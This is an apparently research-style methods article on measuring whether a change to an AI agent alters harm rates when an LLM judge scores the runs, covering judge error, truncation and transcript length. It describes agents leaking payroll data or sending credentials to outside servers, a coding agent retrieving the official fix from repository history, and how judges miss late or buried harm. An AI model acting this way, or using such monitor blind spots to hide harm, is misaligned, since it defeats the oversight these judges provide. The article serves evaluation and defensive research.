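# Judging AI agent trajectories after a change to the agent alters their length, format or tool use

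## What a difference in judge scores measures

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. It searches files, runs code, sends messages or edits records, reads the results, and chooses its next step. Safety researchers often alter an agent to see whether it then does more or less harm than the original. One experiment can produce thousands of runs, too many for people to read, so researchers usually have another language model, the judge, mark each run as harmful or harmless. They then report the difference between the percentage of the original agent's runs that the judge marked harmful and the percentage of the altered agent's runs that it marked harmful.

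A change in the agent's behaviour affects the difference in judge scores, and so does a change in how accurately the judge reads the agent's runs. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell which has happened. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare disease rates in two groups using an imperfect diagnosis, and their algebra applies here almost unchanged.

### One run of an office assistant

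An imaginary office assistant can search a shared drive, open files and send mail. A user asks it to send Dana, a colleague, the travel costs for March. The software around the model, called the scaffold, puts this request and a description of the tools into a prompt. The model responds with a tool call to search the drive for "March". The scaffold runs the search and adds the result, two files named "travel" and "payroll", to the text the model sees. The model opens the travel file. It then calls the mail tool to email Dana both files, and the tool returns "sent". The model writes a closing message, "Dana now has the March travel costs", and since that message contains no tool call, the scaffold ends the run.

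The agent loop is the cycle in which the model calls a tool, receives the result and takes its next step. The trajectory is the full record of a run, made up of the agent's text, its tool calls, their results and the final message. The environment is what the tools act on, here the drive and the mail server. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the record of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the office run, the final message is accurate but incomplete. The harm, payroll data in Dana's inbox, shows up in one argument of one tool call.

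A judge reads a transcript, which is a written rendering of the trajectory. Anthropic uses "transcript" and "trajectory" for the same thing, which is fine as long as the transcript is complete. But if the transcript omits the arguments of tool calls to save space, the payroll file is missing from it even though the file is still in the trajectory, and even an excellent judge cannot flag it. A judge's view is the part of the trajectory that the judge sees.

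An intervention is any deliberate change to the agent whose effect someone wants to measure. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the model's internal numerical state while it runs, without changing the weights. A new system prompt changes the standing instructions, and a jailbreak is text written to get the model past its refusals. An approval gate is a part of the scaffold that holds back certain tool calls, such as outgoing mail, until a person or a program approves them. The gate leaves the model unchanged, but it still counts as a change to the agent because, as Anthropic points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

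To measure the effect, the experimenter gives the same tasks to both versions. The version without the intervention is the baseline arm and the version with it is the changed arm. Model outputs vary from run to run, so each task usually gets several runs. The judge then reads every transcript by itself and returns a verdict. (A judge can also look at two outputs side by side and pick the better one, but that yields a win rate, which is a different quantity from a difference in harm rates.)

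### How often the judge is wrong, and in which direction

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts has a sensitivity, which is the share of truly harmful runs it flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless runs it flags. Statisticians more often quote the specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. "Truly harmful" needs a fixed standard, and a reasonable one is the label a careful examiner would assign under a written definition of harm, with access to the whole trajectory and the environment.

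Let *p* be the true harm rate of an arm. Flags come from the harmful runs that the judge catches and from the harmless runs that it flags by mistake, so

> judged harm rate = sensitivity × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this relationship to language-model judges and calls it the classical misclassification relationship. Evans, Guttman and colleagues give the same expression in *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification* for a patient whom a physician may misdiagnose.

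The accuracy a judge reports rarely equals the true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that marks 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong answers as correct. With this judge, a model that gets every answer wrong still scores 30%, and a model that gets every answer right scores 90%. The judge's errors cancel only when true accuracy is 75%. The judged score is too high below that point and too low above it.

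The signed error of an arm is its judged rate minus its true rate, *p*. False alarms raise the judged rate by the false-alarm rate times (1 − *p*), and misses lower it by (1 − sensitivity) times *p*, so the signed error equals the first quantity minus the second.

### Subtracting one arm from the other

Subtract the baseline arm from the changed arm and the result is short:

> judged difference = true difference + (signed error in the changed arm − signed error in the baseline arm)

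Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, states this identity for chat models under different follow-up prompts and also audits a working scorer for such gaps. The identity does not include the judge's overall accuracy. A judge that errs often can still give the right difference if its signed errors match in the two arms. The difference can also be wrong when errors are rare, if nearly all of them fall in one arm and point the same way. A validation study that reports a single accuracy figure over pooled transcripts has therefore not tested the comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the related point that comparing two models with a judge is more fragile than scoring one, because what researchers learned about the judge's errors on one model may not hold for the other.

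Crayton does not present the identity as new and traces it to epidemiology, starting with a 1954 paper by the statistician Irwin Bross. The usual significance test for a two-by-two table assumes that every case is classified correctly, and Bross asked how misclassification affects the test's conclusions. He observed that classifying cases as "lived" or "died" carries almost no risk of error, that a complex diagnosis carries considerable risk, and that a crude survey scale can err in both directions. Checking whether an email left the server is like recording "lived" or "died", while judging whether a run was harmful is usually closer to making a diagnosis. Evans and colleagues credit Bross with showing that observed proportions can be badly biased and that correcting them requires knowing both the false-positive and false-negative rates.

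If the judge has the same sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate in both arms, the subtraction simplifies:

> judged difference = (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × true difference

If a judge has the same error rates in both arms, the measured difference in the rate of harmful runs is the true difference multiplied by the judge's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the multiplier is 0.85, so a true fall of 10 percentage points is measured as a fall of 8.5. The signed error in the measured rate still differs between the arms, because they contain different numbers of harmful runs, but this only shrinks the measured difference. The difference keeps its correct sign as long as the judge flags a larger share of harmful runs than of harmless ones.

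Gullen, Bearman and Johnson found in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968) that, under their assumptions, the apparent difference between two samples is never larger than the real one. It also has the same direction, provided that each kind of error stays below 50%. With 10% errors in each direction, the apparent difference is 80% of the real one. The smaller difference is harder to detect, which reduces statistical power. So a researcher who knows only that the judge's error rates are below 50% and equal in the two arms can treat a measured change as a conservative estimate.

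The simple formula in Gullen and colleagues assumes that the error rates are the same in both groups and that every person is recorded in the correct group. An agent experiment meets the second assumption because the experimenter knows which version produced each run, but it does not guarantee equal error rates. The judge sees the intervention's effects on the transcript's length, wording and tool calls, and any of these can alter how often the judge is right.

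Epidemiologists call unequal error rates differential misclassification. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) spells out the version that matters most here, in which the measurement of an outcome is less sensitive among the exposed than among the unexposed. Replace "exposed" with "steered" or "jailbroken" and the set-up is the same. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives what then happens to a judged difference. In terms of false alarms his formula is

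> judged difference = (baseline sensitivity − baseline false-alarm rate) × true difference + (change in sensitivity) × *p* + (change in false-alarm rate) × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the true harm rate of the changed arm and each "change" is the changed arm's value minus the baseline's. The opening term is the harmless rescaling. The other two remain even when the true difference is zero.

### A fall of 8.5 points with no change in harm

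Suppose the true harm rate is 20% in both arms, so the intervention has not changed how harmful the agent is. The judge's false-alarm rate is 5% in both arms, but its sensitivity is 0.90 in the baseline arm and only 0.475 in the changed arm, where the transcripts are much longer and the judge misses more of the harm.

Suppose each arm has 1,000 runs, of which 200 are harmful and 800 are harmless. In the baseline arm, the judge correctly flags 180 of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 40 of the harmless ones, for a total of 220, or 22.0%. In the changed arm, it correctly flags only 95 harmful runs and again wrongly flags 40 harmless ones, for a total of 135, or 13.5%. To the researcher, harm appears to fall by 8.5 points, more than a third of its baseline level. The identity gives the same figure, because the signed error is +2.0 points in the baseline arm and −6.5 points in the changed arm,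 a difference of −8.5.

If the judge's sensitivity had stayed at 0.90 and the intervention had halved the harm rate from 20% to 10%, the measured rates would also have been 22.0% and 13.5%. No significance test on the verdicts can distinguish a real drop in harm from a drop in the judge's sensitivity that produces the same rates.

How a given loss of sensitivity changes the gap in judge scores depends on the intervention's true effect on the harm rate. In each row below, the baseline arm has a true harm rate of 20% and a judged rate of 22.0%.

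| True harm rate, changed arm | True change | Judged rate and change if sensitivity stays at 0.90 | Judged rate and change if sensitivity drops to 0.475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 points | 13.5% (−8.5) | 9.25% (−12.75) |
| 20% | none | 22.0% (none) | 13.5% (−8.5) |
| 30% | +10 points | 30.5% (+8.5) | 17.75% (−4.25) |
| 40% | +20 points | 39.0% (+17.0) | 22.0% (none) |

When sensitivity is unequal, the judge's scores overstate a real fall in the harm rate, show a fall where nothing changed, and show an improvement where the rate rose by 10 points. The bottom row is probably the worst for anyone relying on the result, because the intervention doubled the harm rate but the two judged rates are identical.

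The direction of the distortion depends on which arm has the lower sensitivity. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulates estimates of an odds ratio, the odds of infection among the vaccinated divided by the odds among the unvaccinated. When the test had a sensitivity of 0.975 in the vaccinated and 0.925 in the unvaccinated, the median estimate was 1.09 times the true ratio, which makes the vaccine look worse than it is. Swapping the two sensitivities brought the figure to 0.96, which makes the vaccine look better than it is. Similarly, a judge that misses a larger share of unsafe behavior in the changed arm makes a dangerous change look safer, while one that misses more in the baseline arm can make a harmless change look dangerous.

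False alarms deserve more attention than they usually get, because a change in the false-alarm rate affects the judge's scores on harmless runs, which are normally the majority, while a change in sensitivity affects only the scores on harmful ones. At a true harm rate of 20%, an extra point of false alarms moves the judged difference by 0.8 points, and a lost point of sensitivity moves it by 0.2. The false fall above required a 42.5-point drop in sensitivity, but a false-alarm rate about 10.6 points higher in one arm would produce a gap of the same size. At a true rate of 1%, a judge that lost all its sensitivity in the changed arm would shift the difference by less than a point. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias* examined realistic error levels from medical screening and attributed most of the bias in a difference between two proportions to the false-positive rates, particularly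 the gap between them.

Sensitivity can also fall when the judge's accuracy on each kind of harmful run stays the same, because sensitivity is an average over the harmful runs in an arm. Suppose a judge catches nearly every blatant leak of payroll data but hardly any subtle ones, and the intervention replaces blatant leaks with subtle ones. The judge's accuracy on each kind of leak doesn't change, but its sensitivity is lower in the changed arm, so the judged harm rate falls. Testing the judge on the baseline's harmful runs would not reveal this drop in sensitivity.

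### Why more runs do not help

In the running example, a larger sample makes the researcher more confident of a false result. The true difference is zero, but the estimate approaches a fall of 8.5 points as the number of runs grows. If the runs are independent, 100 per arm give an expected 95% confidence interval from a fall of 19.0 points to a rise of 2.0, which includes zero. With 1,000 runs per arm, the interval narrows to a fall of between 5.2 and 11.8 points and no longer includes zero. With 10,000, it narrows further, to a fall of between 7.4 and 9.6 points.

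Random error shrinks as a study grows. Systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*. A confidence interval computed from judge verdicts covers only random error. It describes how much the judged difference might change if someone repeated the experiment with the same two agents and the same judge, which would make the same kinds of mistake again.

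A reader who has only the published percentages can still roughly check whether judge error could explain the whole result. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* shows how unequal the error would have to be. The check uses ratios instead of differences. In the running example, the judge flags baseline runs 1.63 times as often as changed runs (22.0 divided by 13.5). For judge error to explain all of that, the judge must be at least 1.63 times as likely to flag a harmful baseline run as a harmful changed one, or at least 1.63 times as likely to flag a harmless baseline run as a harmless changed one. The sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.475 have a ratio of 1.89, which meets the first condition. If neither condition is believable for a particular judge and intervention, some of the reported fall must be real. If either is plausible, the fall may still be real, but the percentages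 alone do not establish it.

### Schultzberg's reversal

The running example relies on a very large loss of sensitivity, but Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, works out a case in which a gap of three points is enough to cause problems. In his example, which comes from product development, a team changes a system built on a language model and uses a judge's scores of outputs from the old and new versions to decide whether to release the change. A positive verdict here means that the output is good, whereas in the running example it flagged harm, but the algebra is the same.

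Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so its false-alarm rate is 0.05. The change to the agent raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. A judge with equal accuracy on both versions would report 0.85 (0.90 − 0.05) times that gain, or 1.7 points. If the judge's sensitivity drops to 0.87 on the new version's outputs, the reported gain falls by 0.03 × 65%, or 1.95 points. The team then sees a loss of 0.25 points and, if it trusts the judge, rejects a real improvement.

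These figures come from Schultzberg's worked example, not from measurements of a real judge. The example also makes a reversal more likely, because the true effect is small and the pass rate is high, so the lost sensitivity affects most of the outputs. At a harm rate of 20%, a three-point loss of sensitivity would move the difference by only 0.6 points. The example is still relevant, because teams often look for improvements of a point or two, and most validation studies would not detect a three-point gap in sensitivity. Schultzberg names one documented source of such gaps, which is that judges tend to favour text they generated themselves. He notes that swapping the underlying model may introduce a gap, while a small edit to the prompt does not.

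He also calculates how often a team would be misled. With 1,000 tasks per arm, a true pass rate of 60% for the old version and a true gain of 1.6 points, the three-point deficit gives the measured difference the wrong sign 58% of the time. Sampling noise accounts for part of that, because the standard error of the difference at this sample size is about 2.2 points if the two samples are independent. More tasks would reduce the noise and move the 58% towards 100%.

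A researcher who cannot measure the judge's error rates in each arm may still be willing to put a ceiling on how far they differ. Schultzberg shows that if neither sensitivity nor specificity differs between the arms by more than some amount, the distortion cannot exceed that amount either. The true effect lies between the measured effect minus the ceiling and the measured effect plus the ceiling, with both ends divided by the baseline multiplier of 0.85. For the measured loss of 0.25 points and a ceiling of three points, the range runs from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2, so the measurement gives almost no information about the direction of the effect. The 8.5-point fall in the running example would still clearly be a loss under the same ceiling. Whether a ceiling that low is justified depends on how the intervention changed the transcripts. The derivation also makes the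 simplifying assumption that the judge's error rates are constant across tasks within a comparison.

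## Recording how the intervention changed the transcripts

Schultzberg's method needs a low limit on how much judge error can differ between arms. Such a limit is believable if the intervention barely changed the runs, but not if they are twice as long and half of the tool calls no longer parse. A researcher should therefore record summary statistics for each arm's transcripts, and should do so before reading any judge score. Someone who already knows that the harm rate fell can easily find reasons to exclude runs that weaken the result.

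### What to count in each arm

The counts require a complete log of every run. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a proxy, a small relay server between the scaffold and the model provider, to record one. The proxy forwards each request without changing its content and stores the request, the response, the tool calls and the token counts. Each request includes the tool results returned since the previous call, so the stored calls contain nearly the whole run. They omit any result that arrives after the last model call, as can happen when a run hits its step limit, so the researcher has to log that result separately.

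From such a log the researcher can fill in this table for each arm:

| Figure | How to count it | What a gap between the arms may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | With the judge's own tokenizer, each piece of text once; median and 95th percentile | The judge has more text to read in one arm and may overlook more harm there |
| Steps per run | Number of model calls | The agent had more chances to do harm, and the harm may lie deeper in the transcript |
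| Tool calls per run | Separately for each tool | More of the agent's conduct is in actions, which a judge may read less well than prose |
| Runs longer than the judge's context window | Share of runs, after setting aside room for the judge's instructions | The judge sees cut transcripts, or returns no verdict, more often in one arm |
| Calls that parse | Share of attempted calls, before the scaffold repairs or retries them | The agent may look safer only because its calls fail |
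| Place of the work | Share of the agent's output in prose, call arguments, code and files | Harm may have moved to a part that the judge's view leaves out |
| Reasons for stopping | Finished, refused, waiting for approval, step limit, crash | Runs may end before the harmful step, or without a final message |
| Context dropped or summarised by the scaffold | Share of runs affected and tokens removed | The agent may have lost its instructions, and the judge may have lost the evidence |

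A difference between the arms in one of these rows is a reason to test the judge, but does not by itself show that the judge errs more in one arm. The judge may also err more in one arm when the rows are equal. For example, the intervention described earlier, which replaces blatant payroll leaks with subtle ones, could leave every figure in the table unchanged.

Billed tokens are a poor measure of transcript length because the scaffold usually resends the history with every call. If a run starts with a 1,000-token prompt and each of its 20 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript is 21,000 tokens long, but the provider bills 210,000 input tokens. Doubling the number of calls roughly doubles the transcript length and nearly quadruples the billed input tokens.

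The record should separately note how much of the agent's reasoning the transcripts include. Zeng and colleagues point out that some providers expose a model's full reasoning (Kimi K3), some return a summary (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and some return none (the Claude models). If the intervention swaps one model for another, the judge may see the agent's reasoning in only one arm.

The count of calls that parse has to come from the model's raw output. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), propose reporting a schema compliance rate, the share of outputs that parse without the scaffold's intervention. One of the scaffolds in their experiment retries malformed outputs, and a count taken after the retries would hide those failures. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents ask before acting, reports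 1,625 attempted calls in its valid runs, none of which the schema rejected. With figures like these for each arm, a reader can rule out broken calls as the reason for a fall in harm.

The reason a run stopped matters most when runs have a step limit. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use tasks, caps runs at 20 steps. When Gemini 3.5 Flash's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its pass rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. At high effort, the model hit the cap in 91.9% of its failed rounds because repetitive reasoning loops used up the steps. The cap also hides how much longer the runs would have become without it. In a safety test, an agent like this could look safer because it ran out of steps before reaching the harmful act. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) reports runs that reached its 100-action limit separately from runs in which the agent quit.

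The last row of the table concerns what both the agent and the judge can read. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) studies a scaffold that keeps the most recent tool results in the agent's context and replaces older ones with a placeholder. In these search runs, tool results make up most of the context by the end, so a transcript rendered from the agent's final context would show the judge placeholders instead of much of the evidence. If the transcript is rendered from the full log instead, the judge may blame the agent for ignoring a warning that had already left its context. The researcher should keep the full log and mark in it what the agent could still see at each step.

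### Steering that changes how often an agent calls tools

Two 2026 papers by the same group, from July and August, show how far activation steering can change the tool-call row. In the July paper, *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues instructed five open models to begin every turn with a heading such as Reasoning, Code, Search or AskUser. They recorded each model's internal state at the headings of example runs and subtracted the average state at a tool heading from the average state at a Reasoning heading. Adding this difference to the model's state just before it chooses its next heading makes a tool call less likely, and removing the state's component along that direction makes one more likely.

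The tasks covered three domains: maths problems, where the tool runs code; questions about current facts (called Time), where it searches; and vague requests (called Intention), where it asks the user for details. Averaging the paper's results over the five models gives these numbers of tool calls per query:

| Domain | Steered towards fewer calls | Unsteered | Steered towards more calls |
|---|---|---|---|
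| Maths | 0.48 | 2.65 | 3.25 |
| Time | 1.44 | 1.74 | 2.97 |
| Intention | 1.92 | 2.92 | 3.86 |

The same method removed about 80% of the calls in maths but only 17% in Time, where one model, Mistral-Nemo, made no fewer calls (1.19 before, 1.20 after). A table pooled over all tasks would hide this difference, so the per-arm figures are worth splitting by task type. The unsteered models seem to have used a tool prompt from earlier work without the headings, so the prompt may account for some of the change between them and the steered models. The comparison between the two steered columns doesn't have this problem.

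The August paper, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, uses no headings. The experimenters gave a model a search tool, a calculator and a Python tool, and ranked a few thousand questions by how strongly the model tended to start its answer with a tool call. They computed the steering direction by subtracting the model's average internal state on the low-ranking questions from its average on the high-ranking ones. They then added a multiple of this direction to the model's internal state while it answered new questions.

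Without steering, the share of questions on which the model called a tool ranged from 0.07 for Qwen3-4B to 0.83 for a 30-billion-parameter model of the same family. Steering with a strength of −2 reduced the share to 0.00 for all five models. At +2, it rose to 1.00 for four of them and to 0.82 for Qwen3-4B. An experimenter can therefore make the same model go from never calling a tool to calling one in nearly every run, without changing the prompt.

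Strong steering also damaged the tool calls. At a strength of +3, Qwen3-4B began to produce malformed calls in one of its test environments, and at high strengths Gemma and gpt-oss called tools that did not exist. The experimenters counted a response as a tool call as soon as the model emitted the marker that opens one, so a call rate of 1.00 does not mean that the tools ran. In the July experiments, when Chen and colleagues derived and applied their direction in a JSON format instead of headings, tool use fell but accuracy collapsed because the model's output was malformed. In a test for harm, a researcher might have mistaken that output for restraint.

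Both papers use short tasks and measure accuracy and tool use, not harm, so they provide no direct evidence about judge error. They do show that the same intervention can change both an agent's actual behaviour and its transcripts. With live search, steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on obscure factual questions from 0.29 to 0.56, at about 1.1 searches per question. The steered transcripts also contain search results that the unsteered ones lack. Both experiments set out to change tool use, but steering aimed at something else, such as refusal, may change the number of tool calls as a side effect.

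### Reasoning effort, fine-tuning, prompts and approval gates

Many models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much computation they spend before answering or acting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varied this setting while keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold fixed. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, higher effort lengthened the average run from 14.7 model calls to 28.4. Harder problems and failure don't explain the extra length, since the model solved the same tasks at every setting.

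More reasoning does not always lengthen a run. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls on tasks that it solved at every setting, against 5.4 at low effort, apparently because it took more actions in place of reasoning. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, so the exact averages are noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), which has agents train language models, GPT-5.3 Codex used 10.6 million tokens per run at medium effort and 29.1 million at high, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max used slightly fewer at medium than at low. Because the effect varies, an experimenter has to count the calls or tokens in each arm to know which arm's runs are longer.

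Fine-tuning can change how much text an agent writes while barely changing the number of steps it takes. *ASTRA* (2026) compares a model before fine-tuning, after training on demonstrations, and after further reinforcement learning. The number of steps hardly changed, but the original model wrote the most text, the model trained on demonstrations wrote the least, and the final model came in between. A table that listed only steps would not have shown that fine-tuning shortened the transcripts.

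A new prompt can also change transcripts a lot. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt from earlier work, which makes the agent write down its confidence and doubts at every step, doubled the agent's output tokens. In their own experiments, they correct agents by inserting a message partway through a run, such as a diagnosis followed by suggested next actions. If that message stays in the transcript, the judge can tell which arm the transcript came from.

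Fewer measurements exist for approval gates, but it is fairly clear how they appear in the transcript. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a scaffold for personal agents, the approval request shows the user the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the reason for the call. When the agent asks the user a question, it receives the answer as a tool result. A count of tool calls would therefore include calls the user rejected, and a count of tool results would include answers the user typed. The log should record proposed, approved and executed calls separately.

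A gate can also end runs early if nobody answers the agent's request for permission. *DelegationBench* took runs that had ended with such a request, sent a fixed approval and let the agent continue. The agent then acted in 66.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Counting an unanswered request as either a refusal or a completed action would therefore misstate what the gate did.

### One model in two scaffolds

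Changing the scaffold can alter most of the entries in the table at once. Zhang and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. The model solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standardised scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. The figures come from a leaderboard published by Morph, a vendor, and the scaffolds differ in too many ways to tell which feature accounts for the gap.

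The scaffold changed what the agent accomplished, and presumably the transcripts as well. This 9.5-point gap is not judge error, because SWE-bench Pro scores an agent by running tests on its code and doesn't need a language model to read the transcript.

Zhang and colleagues' own controlled experiment shows the two kinds of change together. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from the related benchmark SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history, up to about 200,000 tokens. The improved one caps the context at 32,000 tokens, summarises older steps, gives the model shorter tool descriptions and retries failed tools. Moving GPT-5.4 from the minimal to the improved scaffold raised its success rate from 55.0% to 58.5% and cut its token use from 18.9 million to 9.7 million. Zhang and colleagues also concluded from the logs that the improved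 scaffold reduced malformed outputs and repeated exploration.

Summarising an agent's history can make its runs longer. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) found that a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder 480B took 15% more turns on average when its scaffold summarised the history than when the scaffold left it alone. The paper suggests that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise have led the agent to stop. In another configuration, replacing old tool results with placeholders lengthened the runs, but summarising did not.

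### Why comparing runs of similar length does not help

When one arm's runs are much longer, dropping the runs that exceed the judge's context window, or comparing only runs of similar length, can create a difference where there was none. Both methods select runs by length, which is itself an effect of the intervention.

Suppose the judge is always right about transcripts it can read in full. The changed arm has 100 runs, 20 of them harmful, but 16 of the harmful runs and 24 of the harmless ones are too long for the judge. If the researcher drops these 40 runs, 4 of the remaining 60 are harmful, so the reported harm rate is 6.7% instead of 20%. If the baseline arm also has 20 harmful runs in 100 and all 100 are short enough to judge, the harm rate appears to fall by 13.3 percentage points, even though the true rates are equal.

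The error arises because harm is more common in the long runs (16 of 40) than in the short ones (4 of 60). If harm had been equally common in both, 12 of the 60 short runs would have been harmful and the rate would have stayed at 20%. The researcher can't tell which case applies without verdicts on the runs that the judge couldn't read.

Matching runs by length across the two arms can also mislead, because it may compare easy tasks with hard ones. If easy tasks take the baseline agent 10 steps and hard tasks take 20, and the intervention doubles both, then comparing 20-step runs sets the baseline's hard tasks against the changed agent's easy ones. If 30% of runs on hard tasks and 10% of runs on easy tasks are harmful in both arms, the matched comparison shows a fall of 20 percentage points, even though the intervention changed neither rate. Dropping a task from both arms whenever either run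 is too long keeps the tasks the same, but the result then holds only for tasks whose runs stayed short under the intervention, and those may be the tasks it affected least.

Matching can also remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. If an intervention makes an agent take more steps, the agent has more opportunities to do harm, and any resulting harm is part of the intervention's effect. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol looked up the official fix in the repository's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. If some of those lookups happened because the agent explored for longer, a comparison at equal length would leave them out.

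It is safe to group runs by something fixed before they began, such as the task or its difficulty rating. Runs that the judge could not read should stay in the denominator, counted as unjudged. In the example, the changed arm then has 4 runs known to be harmful, 56 known to be harmless and 40 unknown, so its harm rate is between 4% and 44%. Narrowing that range requires judging the long runs.

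## Judging trajectories that have become longer

An intervention that lengthens an agent's runs can make the judge miss more harm in two ways. The transcript may exceed the judge's context window, the most text a model can read at once, and the harmful step may be in the part the judge never receives. Or the judge may receive the harmful step but overlook it in the longer transcript. A researcher can detect the first problem by counting tokens, but detecting the second is harder because it requires long runs whose correct verdict the researcher already knows.

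### Text that never reaches the judge

In the running example, the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.90 in the baseline arm to 0.475 in the changed arm. Truncation alone can produce that drop. Suppose the judge reads only the first 100,000 tokens of each transcript. Every baseline run has 80,000 tokens and every changed run has 200,000. Each harmful run contains one harmful step, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in the run.

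In the baseline arm the harmful step always reaches the judge, which flags 90% of the harmful runs. In the changed arm it reaches the judge half the time. The rest of the time, the judge reads 100,000 tokens of harmless work and flags the run at its false-alarm rate of 5%:

> sensitivity in the changed arm = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475

With a true harm rate of 20% in both arms, this sensitivity gives the false fall from 22.0% to 13.5%. The judge is as good at reading as it was before. For other lengths, the sensitivity is 0.05 plus 0.85 times the share of the transcript that the judge reads:

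| Length of changed runs (tokens) | Share read | Sensitivity | Judged harm rate | False fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 | 100% | 0.90 | 22.0% | none |
| 125,000 | 80% | 0.73 | 18.6% | 3.4 points |
| 200,000 | 50% | 0.475 | 13.5% | 8.5 points |
| 400,000 | 25% | 0.26 | 9.3% | 12.8 points |

Real run lengths vary, so the mean length is not enough for this calculation. If half the changed runs had 80,000 tokens and half had 320,000, the mean would still be 200,000, but the sensitivity would be 0.61 (assuming harm is equally common in both halves).

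The position of the harm matters as much as the length of the run. Agents often look around before they act, so the harmful step may come late. If it always came in the second half of a 200,000-token run, a judge reading only the first half would flag 5% of the changed arm's runs, whether they were harmful or not. Reading the last 100,000 tokens instead would restore the sensitivity to 0.90, provided the judge also gets the user's request from the start of the run. Truncation reduces sensitivity less when the harm is repeated. With two harmful steps at independent random positions, the judge sees at least one in 75% of runs, and the sensitivity is 0.69.

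A researcher who can't avoid truncation could have the judge read the same share of every transcript instead of the same number of tokens. Reading 40% of each run gives a sensitivity of 0.39 in both arms, as long as harm occurs at similar relative positions in both. This removes the false fall, but a true fall of 10 points would show up as only 3.4 points.

Overlong input sometimes causes an error instead of a silent cut. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, sent judges up to hundreds of screenshots in one request. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted the requests, while Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about payload size, number of images or context window. Such errors are easier to notice than a cut, but the runs that couldn't be judged will mostly be the long ones, so they too should stay in the count as unjudged.

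### Text that the judge overlooks

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured how well a judge times its flags in runs of different lengths. They had language models write runs of a coding agent that goes rogue at a known step, for example by sending credentials to an outside server, along with clean runs of the same tasks. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read each run one step at a time, and only its first flag counted.

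Their early intervention rate is the share of flagged rogue runs in which the judge's first flag falls on the first rogue step or one of the next three. A flag before the first rogue step earns no credit, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet.

The judge's rate was 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps, 0.59 on runs of 9 to 14 and 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. Part of this fall probably comes from the measure rather than from the judge getting worse on longer runs. Felicia and colleagues also tested a detector made of 847 fixed text patterns, which checks every step the same way however long the run is. Its rate still fell from 0.34 to 0.18, a proportionally larger drop than the judge's.

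Two features of the measure could cause this. First, the window is always four steps, so it covers a smaller share of a longer run. A flag on a randomly chosen step lands in the window 67% of the time if the run has 6 steps and turns rogue at the third, but 22% of the time if it has 18 steps and turns rogue at the ninth. Second, the measure uses only the first flag, and longer runs tend to have more innocent steps before the rogue one, any of which could draw a false alarm first. False alarms were common in this part of the experiment, where the judge flagged 36.4% of the clean runs. The breakdown by length covers timing, not the share of rogue runs that the judge caught, so it can't be used to estimate sensitivity for the formulas above.

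In the same runs, the early intervention rate was 0.52 when the judge saw only the current step, 0.59 when it also saw the previous five steps, and 0.55 when it saw the full history. Felicia and colleagues conclude that irrelevant early steps dilute the signal. That may be right, but the gap between 0.59 and 0.55 is only about one standard error if the two sets of verdicts are independent. No run had more than 20 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about judging runs with hundreds of steps.

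In older tests, models did poorly at finding errors in long transcripts. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 logs from research and software agents, in which human annotators marked 841 errors. A log filled a large part of a model's input limit or exceeded it. The models had to give both the type and the location of the errors, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a joint accuracy of 11%. This task is much harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

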